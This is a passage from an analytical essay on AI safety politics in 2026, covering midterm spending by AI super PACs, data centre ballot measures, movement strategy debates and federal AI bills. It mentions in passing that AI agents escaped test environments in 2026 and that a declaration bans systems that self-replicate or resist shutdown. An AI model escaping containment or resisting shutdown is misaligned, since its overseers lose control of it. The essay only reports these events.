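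| Pro-industry money | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 6 lost |

Every Democrat won and all but one of the Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI debate supported them. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. Singer might have done better if voters had chosen on AI safety alone. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of AI money, but it shows no sign of a large one.

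The victory of the one Republican winner, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, is hard to credit to Public First. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent almost $13.5 million opposing his rival. Ricketts had AI safety money behind him, but an anti-technology ad also attacked him over tax breaks for Meta.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. All ten candidates they opposed lost, or 11 of 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is counted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and several held seats that were already vulnerable. Representatives Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan had each won by less than four points in 2024 and could have lost in a much smaller Democratic wave.

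The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. His defeat is the most interesting result on the populists' list because a swing towards Democrats can't explain it, but local issues or the candidates themselves could have decided a single race.

Committees can also improve their records by backing near-certain winners. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, Bores's, according to CNBC. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that Leading the Future spent a combined $1.26 million on two Republicans who won without a run-off, so their races were never close. White found the same tactic in the crypto industry's main super PAC network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

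Newsweek compared the results with its own ratings of members of Congress, which ran from AI sceptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated by the morning after the election, 13 were boosters. That would suggest a penalty for supporting AI only if boosters made up less than about 87 percent of the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans were also much friendlier to data centres than Democrats on the same scale, so in a bad year for Republicans, most of the losers were likely to be friendly to them.

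### Data centres on the ballot

The local ballot measures are much clearer evidence because people voted directly on data centres. In early counts, the side favouring restrictions won 40 of 41 measures. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) later counted 46 wins out of 47, across ten states. The side favouring restrictions took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes.

The measures ranged from advisory questions to permanent bans. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centres that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the rezoning of roughly 546 acres, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

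Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The measure did not use the words "data center". Restrictions averaged 76 percent support in measures that used those words and 64 percent in those that did not. Voters seem to object to data centers more than to large industrial projects in general, though only nine measures left the words out.

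These votes can't be projected onto the whole country, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot in towns where residents are already angry enough to collect signatures or where a council feels pressure to hold a vote. Still, ordinary local variation is unlikely to explain such large margins, and the towns included rural and suburban places.

The votes don't show why people opposed data centres, because someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone and someone who wants a lower electricity bill would both have voted for the ban. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that candidates' complaints were much like those of local campaigners. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem voters could see.

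### What the exit polls measured

After the election, campaigners cited an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. News reports paraphrase the question instead of quoting it, and they disagree about its subject. Gage describes it as "AI and data centers", while *Reason* describes it as "AI data centers", as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) in its account of the exit polls. The first version could include chatbots, jobs and superintelligence, while the second is only about the buildings.

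Neither version measures concern about extinction, or shows whether voters are worried at all and, if so, about what. An electrician who voted for a candidate for supporting data centres could truthfully call them a major factor and would be among the 56 percent.

The question also let people call several issues major factors, rather than choose one as the most important. In an NBC poll from October, only 3 percent said data centres were the most important issue facing the country. That figure is a better starting point for estimating the number of issue voters, though it too is about data centres.

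The exit polls suggest that opposition to data centres had little effect on how Republicans voted. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In Ohio's Senate race, opponents of data centres favoured Democrat Sherrod Brown, as did younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, according to CBS News (2026). These groups probably overlapped a lot, so the figures can't show which of these factors decided people's votes.

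Democrats had a 21-point lead on AI data centres among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to the campaign group Climate Power (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But in NBC's exit polls, voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, 2026). The lead on data centres may therefore reflect a general preference for Democrats rather than a separate effect of the issue.

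Winning candidates rarely mentioned extinction when they explained their victories. Most references in the speeches collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) were to data centres, Elon Musk or powerful companies. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia was an exception. He said Silicon Valley's leaders were digging bunkers for themselves while warning that the AI they were creating "risks human extinction". His main target was still the people building AI, but he said this after winning a Senate race by 18 points, so at least one successful politician doesn't think the subject is too strange for a general audience.

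### How to isolate the effect of AI

To find out whether AI changed votes, researchers could compare districts where AI was a campaign issue with similar districts where it wasn't. The districts would need the same party balance, similar candidates and about the same total spending. The estimate would then be:

Effect of AI = change in targeted districts − change in similar untargeted districts

Suppose the Democratic share rose from 48 to 54 percent in districts with AI ads and from 48 to 53 percent in similar districts without them. The Democratic wave would account for five of the six points, and the AI ads for one. In the scorecards they published after the election, committees credited themselves with the whole result.

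Even this comparison could be misleading, because committees choose where to spend. If Tomorrow Together picked Republicans whose private polling was already terrible, its targets would have done worse than similar Republicans even if its ads had no effect. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning precincts to receive leaflets about AI, leaflets about prices, or no leaflets, and then comparing the official results. Including the price leaflets would let them test whether AI worked better than an ordinary Democratic message.

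To be useful to a movement on existential risk, the AI leaflets would need two versions, one about electricity bills and one about losing control of superintelligence. If only the electricity version changed votes, the movement would know that its allies had a good election issue but that it still needed one of its own. Researchers could also test the issue by checking whether Democratic candidates gained more in towns that voted on data centres than in similar towns nearby.

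### Does money from AI companies help?

AI safety groups had an obvious reason to accept this money in 2026, because few other donors could match Leading the Future's funding. If they had not defended Bores, other politicians might have concluded that writing an AI safety law would end their careers. Leicht acknowledges this argument but thinks the groups could have handled the race better.

The money will probably grow. Leicht expects many AI company employees to become very rich when their employers go public, and many of them care about safety. He thinks their donations could help presidential candidates develop AI policies before 2028. They could also pay for campaigns aimed at voters the existing groups don't reach, such as conservatives who want strict security rules for advanced AI but little other regulation.

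But money from AI companies makes it easy to describe AI safety as a fight between companies. Anthropic's critics can say it wants rules that would burden its competitors. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit linked to Public First from spending its gift on elections. This restriction matters, but the gift can still pay for other work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Few voters who see an attack ad will distinguish between the gift and campaign money.

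Personal donations are different in principle, because an engineer who gives to a candidate promising to slow her employer down may be acting against her own financial interest. But if she owns shares in the company, she also gains when its rivals face stricter rules, and voters can't know which motive matters more to her. AI company staff also disagree about policy. Leicht says some want the most powerful models kept inside the laboratories, others want them released gradually, and a few favour nationalising the companies.

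So far, little evidence suggests that this money has lost candidates votes. Public First's candidates won ten of their first 11 primaries, though many may have been favourites anyway, and its Democrats won in November. The money may do its damage earlier, by discouraging politicians from discussing AI at all. Leicht says that spending by both networks has made candidates avoid the subject, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position. He expects concentrated spending to attract opposing money, and a much smaller sum can cancel it out.

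Leicht proposes more separate organisations, with different donors, policies and party ties. Opponents would then find it harder to campaign against AI safety as the project of one company or social circle. But having many groups could confuse politicians about what the movement wants, and supporters of a single large network argue that money has more power when it is concentrated. Leicht answers that once a group can persuade a politician to care about AI and stand by a position, extra millions add much less.

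The populists' campaign against AI money is also a problem for AI safety groups. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make this money "politically toxic", even though some of its own donors work in the AI industry. If it succeeds, candidates who refuse Leading the Future's help may have to refuse Public First's too.

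## Can such a coalition keep its focus on existential risk?

A movement that recruits people through their worries about jobs, children or electricity bills could end up working only on those worries. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht argued that AI safety groups should not build a popular movement. He wrote that the policies that would reduce the risk keep changing and that progress is hard to see. He also expected more popular causes to take over the movement, politicians to dismiss its support as artificial, and its more extreme members to discredit the experts.

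PauseAI (the international organisation, not the separately led PauseAI US) makes the opposite case. Its argument starts with a politician who believes a good briefing on extinction risk but does nothing, because voters never mention the subject and industry lobbyists often do. PauseAI says it met such a politician at a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

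PauseAI's goal is a binding international treaty that halts development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. It thinks governments will sign one only under five conditions:

1. Enough voters want a pause that politicians gain by supporting it.
2. Enough experts and senior officials consider a pause the responsible course.
3. Several major powers want an agreement, so that staying out looks unattractive.
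4. Specialists have a text and methods of verification ready.
5. Campaigners can turn a sudden event, such as a serious accident, into political action before attention fades.

PauseAI works mainly on persuading voters, making governments more willing to sign an agreement, and preparing for a sudden event. It leaves most of the drafting and expert persuasion to others. It says it built a presence in more than 15 countries in three years on less than $600,000, though it made this claim while asking for donations.

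### Policies that keep changing

People who join a movement commit themselves to its demands, and Leicht thinks many feel betrayed when its leaders drop one. AI safety groups may have to drop demands often, because the technology changes. Leicht gives two examples of demands he now considers unworkable: a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

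A computing threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the rules apply above 10^25 operations, and engineers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years, and soon after that a company could build it without the rules applying. The movement would then have to tell its members that the threshold they had campaigned for no longer protected anyone.

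Leicht compares such a coalition with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind one goal and won. But its supporters did not then unite behind another cause, and UKIP, the party that had pushed hardest for leaving, did badly in the following years. He thinks AI safety has no demand as large and simple as leaving the EU, and that its usual requests, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, are too modest to excite a crowd.

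PauseAI asks only for a pause because it agrees that a movement can't rally behind a long list of careful options. It describes the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and says it would support a better means if one appeared. A demand to stop until AI is safe also stays relevant longer than a numerical limit, since it doesn't depend on how engineers build the next model. Specialists could revise the enforcement rules without volunteers having to learn a new slogan.

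That is a good answer to the problem of outdated thresholds, but far fewer Americans support a halt than support safety standards. An organisation called PauseAI would also find it hard to campaign for something else, whatever its leaders intend. Congress is much more likely to vote on audits than on a pause, so the movement's members would still have to decide whether a modest bill was a useful step or a distraction.

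### Progress that is hard to see

Leicht points out that extinction risk has no measure that would show campaigners whether they are succeeding. If the chance of extinction fell from 10 percent to 5, nobody would notice. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see from the number of deaths whether they are succeeding. Some apparent victories on AI might also make things worse. For example, a company that gives in to public pressure and withholds its strongest model could go on using it internally, where outsiders know less about it.

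Campaigners could count treaty signatures, companies under outside audit, or incidents in which AI agents escape their test environments. The first two would show members whether politicians had done what the movement asked. None would measure the danger very well. A year with fewer escapes might mean that AI had become safer, or that models had become better at hiding what they did. (Opponents of nuclear weapons could at least count warheads.)

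PauseAI doesn't have a full answer to this question. One of its Australian volunteers says the measures of success are vaguer than those in a day job in IT. Members may judge progress by the size of protests or the number of meetings with politicians, both of which can rise for years without making anyone safer.

### More popular causes

Many people would join out of anger at technology companies, and Leicht expects that anger to outlast their interest in extinction risk. If leaders can't give members a clear safety demand, easier causes will replace safety. He fears the coalition would become an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

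PauseAI's experience suggests that such a coalition could lose its focus on existential risk. A founder of its Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The branch tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

A march in London in February 2026 illustrated the trade-off between turnout and focus. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with AI's present harms. About 300 people attended at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. But a supporter who marched complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction.

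PauseAI also reported that people who came because of present harms moved towards supporting a pause during the discussion afterwards. The same supporter disputed this, saying the organisers had chosen the demand for a pause in advance and nobody seemed to have changed their mind. One person can't know what 300 people thought, but the missing sentence in the speech is a warning, because PauseAI had full control over what its speaker said.

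The organisation has rules to keep its local branches focused on existential risk. Branches adopt the same mission statement, refer major press requests to the central office, and use the organisation's name under a licence that the central office can withdraw. These rules could stop a branch from becoming a copyright campaign, but they can't bind allies or legislators, who have more influence over what a law contains.

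Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a different safeguard in *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would admit anyone who opposes superintelligence, whatever their views on AI art, military drones or self-driving cars, but keep those subjects out of the shared demand. An illustrator who hates AI art and a teacher who uses it in lessons could then sign the same petition. Yudkowsky and Soares's model is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a direct line and cooperated on nuclear treaties while each still considered the other a terrible threat.

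People with other worries may see no reason to join a coalition that focuses only on existential risk. A woman whose main concern is her water bill won't attend many meetings that never discuss it. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. In his view, a tiny coalition focused only on existential risk would fail to get extinction into the law just as surely as a large, distracted one.

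*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, cautions AI safety campaigners against a different distraction, commenting on issues such as housing or the Middle East. It compares those who do this to an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid and then keeps posting about zoning. Listeners may conclude that she isn't very worried about the asteroid. The essay blames the polarisation of climate politics partly on fossil fuel companies, whose profits were at stake, and partly on activists who took up every other left-wing cause. It recommends that AI safety groups stay silent on unrelated subjects and recruit champions in both parties.

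One reader replied that avoiding the left had already done harm, because it led people who cared about safety to take jobs at AI companies instead of opposing them from outside. The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. People who believe that can help pass a law on data centres, but they have little reason to prepare for superintelligence.

### Organised support and the moratorium vote

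Leicht argues that politicians listen to callers from an anti-AI group because they take them as a sign that many other voters feel the same, not because they want the group's 5,000 votes. If politicians learn that a well-funded organisation recruited the callers, they will assume that fewer other voters share the callers' view. They may then discount even people who would have called anyway.

Whether organising helps therefore depends on how much staff discount organised calls. Suppose a senator's office gets 100 calls and guesses that each represents 200 voters, or 20,000 in all. An AI safety group then raises the total to 1,000 calls, and the staff become suspicious. If they cut their guess to 50 voters per call, their estimate still rises to 50,000 and the group has gained. If they cut it to 10, the estimate falls to 10,000 and the group has hurt its cause. These numbers are invented,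 and nobody seems to have measured the real discount.

Leicht's main evidence is the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the measure to tie it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety, then abandoned the deal and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. On 1 July, 99 senators voted for her amendment and only Thom Tillis voted against it.

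Leicht credits the moratorium's defeat to popular opposition that reached senators through figures such as Blackburn and Steve Bannon. He thinks it worked because senators considered it genuine and the moratorium's supporters had no good reply. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but he says its contribution was so small compared with Bannon's that the moratorium's supporters couldn't use it to discredit the rest of the opposition.

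The vote count exaggerates how many senators cared, since even Cruz voted to remove the measure once it was clearly going to fail. The opposition was also organised. Bannon has a daily programme and a loyal audience, and child-safety groups and state officials had lobbied for weeks. Senators don't seem to mind someone organising their voters, as long as the organiser has a following they recognise. This weakens Leicht's argument against organising in general, but it is bad news for a new group with a few large donors and no known members.

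PauseAI replies that politicians can't see public concern unless someone organises it. When one of its Australian volunteers first met a politician's staff, the staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls showed widespread worry. American politicians now hear about AI more often, but they may still hear little about extinction.

The moratorium vote is also weak evidence that a broad coalition can reduce existential risk. The coalition's members wanted to protect children, artists and states' rights, and they only had to agree to delete the moratorium. To write a law on dangerous AI, they would have to agree on its provisions.

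### Violence and the radical wing

Leicht thinks AI safety experts are easy to discredit because few people outside the field know their arguments. A strange protest will get more coverage than a good paper, and opponents will blame the whole field for it. He cites the damage done by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded AI safety work before his company collapsed and a jury convicted him of fraud.

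A more serious danger is that someone associated with the movement will hurt people. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after reports that a man linked to Stop AI, a small group that had blocked the company's doors in earlier protests, might attack its staff. Stop AI said it had expelled the man, one of its co-founders, after he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police.

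Transformer reports that the suspect in the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home was arrested outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. Within two days, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house and released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection with him.

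PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence against anyone went against everything it stood for. People in AI safety mostly condemned the attack, while many of those who celebrated it on social media seemed to come from outside the field. Posting on a forum that anyone can join doesn't make someone a member or show that the group influenced him.

PauseAI says it won't ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence. It uses its protests to show how many people support a pause, and tries to keep the protests respectable.

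Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. It can help the moderates. Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) found that moderate civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors as other activists became more radical. In experiments reported by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), participants who read about a group with radical tactics found a moderate group in the same movement more reasonable by comparison and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

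Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older, more moderate organisation.

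Violence appears to work differently. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns from around the world in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015). Armed groups on the same side did not generally help the campaigns succeed, and they tended to reduce participation. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that in the 1960s United States, nearby nonviolent Black protests increased the Democratic vote among white people, while violent ones probably moved white voters towards the Republicans.

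None of this research is about AI, but it suggests that a hunger strike or a blocked doorway might do little harm to an organisation like the Center for AI Safety, and might even help it, while a firebombing would hurt the whole movement. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees them as separate. He doubts the public would see AI safety groups and protest groups that way, because they would share donors. Some of PauseAI's sympathisers doubt that outsiders can tell PauseAI apart from PauseAI US.

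### Leicht's alternative

Leicht proposes separate, narrow organisations instead of one movement, each representing one group on the part of AI that affects it. His model is Encode, which campaigned as a youth group for laws against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Others could represent workers on automation or artists on copyright.

A narrow group is harder to take over because its members know what they joined for. If it embarrasses itself, it does less damage to AI safety experts, since the public doesn't think of it as an AI safety group. In a fight over a particular law, experts can look for organisations whose interests happen to match theirs.

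The weakness is that somebody still has to care about extinction when those interests don't match. A copyright group will support a bill that pays artists whether or not it mentions superintelligence. Encode chose to work on catastrophic risk as well, but a typical artists' association would have no reason to. Leicht's plan would leave the subject to experts, who have already seen Biden's order disappear because few voters knew about it.

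Defenders of PauseAI add that there will be a public movement on AI whatever AI safety groups do, so those groups can only choose whether to take part. The local votes on data centres in 2026 support this argument. Leicht had become less opposed to movement-building by the summer. In 2025 he told funders to keep away from it, but in *The Flood* he wrote that donors who really believed in groups calling for a pause should fund them, as part of a wider range of organisations.

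### The Pro-Human declaration

The largest attempt so far to unite groups focused on extinction risk with other groups behind one text began at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. About 90 political, religious and community leaders attended, and none knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article posted by the Institute for Family Studies. The Future of Life Institute had invited them, and it published the resulting text in March.

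*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) has 33 clauses under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. One clause would ban work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

This demanding request covers development as well as release, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model in-house. Nearby clauses call for off-switches and would forbid systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown. The text doesn't contain the word "extinction". It also doesn't define superintelligence or specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

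The list of supporters is remarkable. The web edition of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) names the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. Steve Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Catherine Bracy, who has complained about how AI safety groups treat critics like her, is on the same list as Geoffrey Miller. (The long list of organisations also includes many small businesses and some duplicates, so its length is not a good measure of support.)

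Signing required fairly little commitment, however, because supporters agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. A union could sign because of the clauses on work and never mention superintelligence again, and the AFL-CIO's resolution three months later included no limit on how powerful AI could become. A poll published with the declaration found that 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proved it safe, only slightly fewer than the 73 percent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI.

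The declaration is also the kind of package that Yudkowsky and Soares advise against. To sign it, someone who wants to stop superintelligence but thinks AI systems might one day deserve legal rights would have to accept a clause against AI personhood. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Soares's institute, signed it anyway. He can consistently support a broad statement without requiring allies to agree with all of it, but his signature suggests that even advocates of a narrow focus saw some value in the package.

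Later events give Leicht some support. Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate power, started a public petition for the declaration. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with billionaires such as Musk and Altman racing to conquer AI, then turns to children, surveillance and energy bills. It mentions "runaway AI" and AI wiping people out, but the ban on superintelligence is not part of its pitch. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a later alliance of more than 50 organisations whose founders include a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, lists five areas of work, including policy, messaging and markets. None of the five mentions superintelligence.

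Other supporters moved the opposite way. In September, at least eight organisations that had endorsed the declaration signed the letter to Senate leaders that described existential risk as plausible. ARI's list of signatories also includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, none of which exists to prevent extinction. Randi Weingarten endorsed the declaration in the spring and asked for a pause in December. The summer's incidents with AI agents probably did more to persuade these supporters than the declaration did, but the coalition had already put them in touch with groups that had a policy ready.

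### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

Allies matter most when a politician offers one of them something at another's expense. On 4 June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, made such an offer in a published draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal safety rules and, in return, preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

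The safety rules were substantial. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements for transparency, critical safety incident reports, whistleblower protections and verification of developers' practices by independent organisations. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to LawAI, a legal research group that wanted to fix the draft rather than defeat it, Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

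Hardly anyone was satisfied with the draft House bill to regulate AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all objected. The White House was already sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Prominent AI safety groups also rejected the draft, and the advertisements with the candlelight vigil targeted Trahan.

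Leicht thinks they reacted this way because they expected growing public concern to bring a better offer later, and because they had committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium. He doubts that most of its members, such as unions and child-safety groups, would ever give up state laws in exchange for rules on the most advanced AI. If he is right, these allies had a veto over AI safety policy. He admits that the draft was very unlikely to pass anyway. His larger worry is that other politicians with unusual ideas about AI safety will now keep quiet to avoid a similar advertisement.

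Someone who cared only about extinction could have rejected the draft too. Laws such as New York's RAISE Act cover the most dangerous models, and the draft might have suspended them during the years when superintelligence could arrive. If the federal rules had been weak, states would have had to wait three years to correct them. But someone who expects superintelligence soon also has reason to prefer a modest law now to a strong one later, so the decision depended on how good the federal rules were.

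The proposal then changed twice:

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Main safety measures | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Great American AI Act (draft) | Transparency, incident reports, outside verification | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development |
| July | FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments, depending on the developer's size | National standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules |
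| December | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | A new regulator that tests advanced AI and can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws stay in force |

The July bill took its rules for advanced AI from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte sponsored the bill, and Trahan was among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

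By 4 December Trahan's revised bill had two serious rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal from Senator Adam Schiff that would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim et al. call the second point "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

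So far, the groups that chose to wait seem to have been right to expect better offers. In six months, Trahan went from a bill that would have preempted state laws to one that leaves the stronger ones in place and gives the government more power over dangerous models. The groups weren't the only reason for the change, because AI agents had also broken out of test environments and Democrats had won the midterms in the meantime. None of these bills has become law, and the June draft might have become a weaker law sooner if its critics had tried to improve it.

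The December bills are also easy for the coalition to support because they strengthen rules on advanced AI without overriding state laws on children and work, so nobody has had to choose between the two. A harder test would be a bill that strictly limited superintelligence but removed those state protections. AI safety groups would have to decide whether to accept it without their allies, and the unions and parents' groups would have to decide whether they cared enough about the extinction clause in their declaration to give up those protections.

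## How much public support is realistic, and how much is enough?

A movement can try to increase the share of people who agree with its demands, the share who choose candidates based on them, or the share who join a group, march or lobby. A senator who sees a poll showing support for an AI safety bill learns that voting for it won't offend many people. She has a stronger reason to act if she thinks 20,000 people in her state will vote against her for opposing the bill, and she will probably think so only if some of them have come to her meetings.

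Many people already agree with AI safety groups, but only about 2 percent of voters both expect AI to cause extinction and rank it among their top two issues. Earlier movements suggest how far support could rise and how governments might respond.

### Why majority support often fails to become law

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later the Senate voted on an amendment by Democrat Joe Manchin and Republican Pat Toomey to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported checks on all buyers. The amendment got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

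One reason was that opponents of gun control cared more. In January 2013 Pew found that 23 percent of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group involved in gun policy, compared with 5 percent of those who put gun control first. Support for gun control was also less firm than polls suggested. In 2016 Maine's voters rejected a ballot measure on background checks, and Nevada's approved one by less than a percentage point. People who like a principle may change their minds when opponents spend months attacking the details, so support for AI safety standards, now at 86 percent, would probably fall during a campaign.

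Congress did pass a gun law in 2022, after another school massacre, with 65 votes in the Senate. It added checks on buyers under 21 but did not require background checks for every sale.

State policy often differs from majority opinion on issues other than guns, too. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state policy on 39 questions, including abortion, health care and education, and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. National polls include very few people from small states like Wyoming, so Lax and Phillips estimated how opinion varied with characteristics such as age, race and education, then applied those estimates to each state's population.

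Matsusaka (2010) used a different measure of the match between policy and opinion. It found that, on ten high-profile issues, states chose the majority's policy 59 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they had chosen at random. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators voted with majority opinion 66 percent of the time.

Public opinion still matters. Lax and Phillips found that states were much more likely to have a policy when more residents wanted it, and that policy matched opinion more often on salient issues. A later study, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, used newer data and confirmed the overall mismatch between policy and opinion. The link between salience and policy is another reason for AI safety groups to make AI risk more salient before trying to raise agreement further.

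### The 3.5 percent figure

Campaigners often say that a movement wins once 3.5 percent of the population takes part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019), a BBC article, reported that nonviolent protests on that scale had never failed.

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to the activist archive Commons Library, all of them had "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government or winning independence for a territory. The 3.5 percent refers only to people who took part in a campaign's largest event, not to everyone who signed a petition or joined a mailing list.

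Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5 percent figure a description of past movements rather than a target for new ones. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth also warns that a movement could reach 3.5 percent and still fail if it hadn't built wider public support.

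That last point makes it hard to know what the crowds achieved. If 12 million people are willing to protest publicly against a government, it has probably already lost the support of many more, including some of its own officials. The crowd may both reveal the government's weakness and add to it.

The figure is a particularly poor guide to passing an American law. Mass protest can topple a government when soldiers refuse to fire, civil servants stop work and the ruler's allies desert him. But an AI bill usually needs the support of a House majority, 60 senators and the president, and a march doesn't force any of them from office. If all 12 million protesters lived in California and New York, most senators could ignore them without risking their seats.

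Americans also have easier ways to pressure politicians than people under a dictatorship. A few thousand voters can defeat a member of Congress without protesting. Twelve million people is also a very high target. Organisers estimated that nearly 7 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against Trump in October 2025, and he stayed in office and kept most of his policies. PauseAI's protests have drawn a few hundred people at most.

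### Four American movements

The table compares four movements by how many people agreed with them, how strongly their supporters felt, which institutions helped and what they achieved.

| Movement | Breadth | Intensity | Institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | Unknown, since there were no modern polls | High; supporters switched parties | Protestant churches | National prohibition from 1920 to 1933 |
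| Nuclear freeze | 72% support in 1983 | Very large protests, but few issue voters | Churches, unions, city councils | No freeze, but major arms agreements later |
| Gun-rights groups | A minority on background checks | High; supporters give money and lobby | National Rifle Association (NRA), gun clubs, shops | Blocked many federal bills, but not all |
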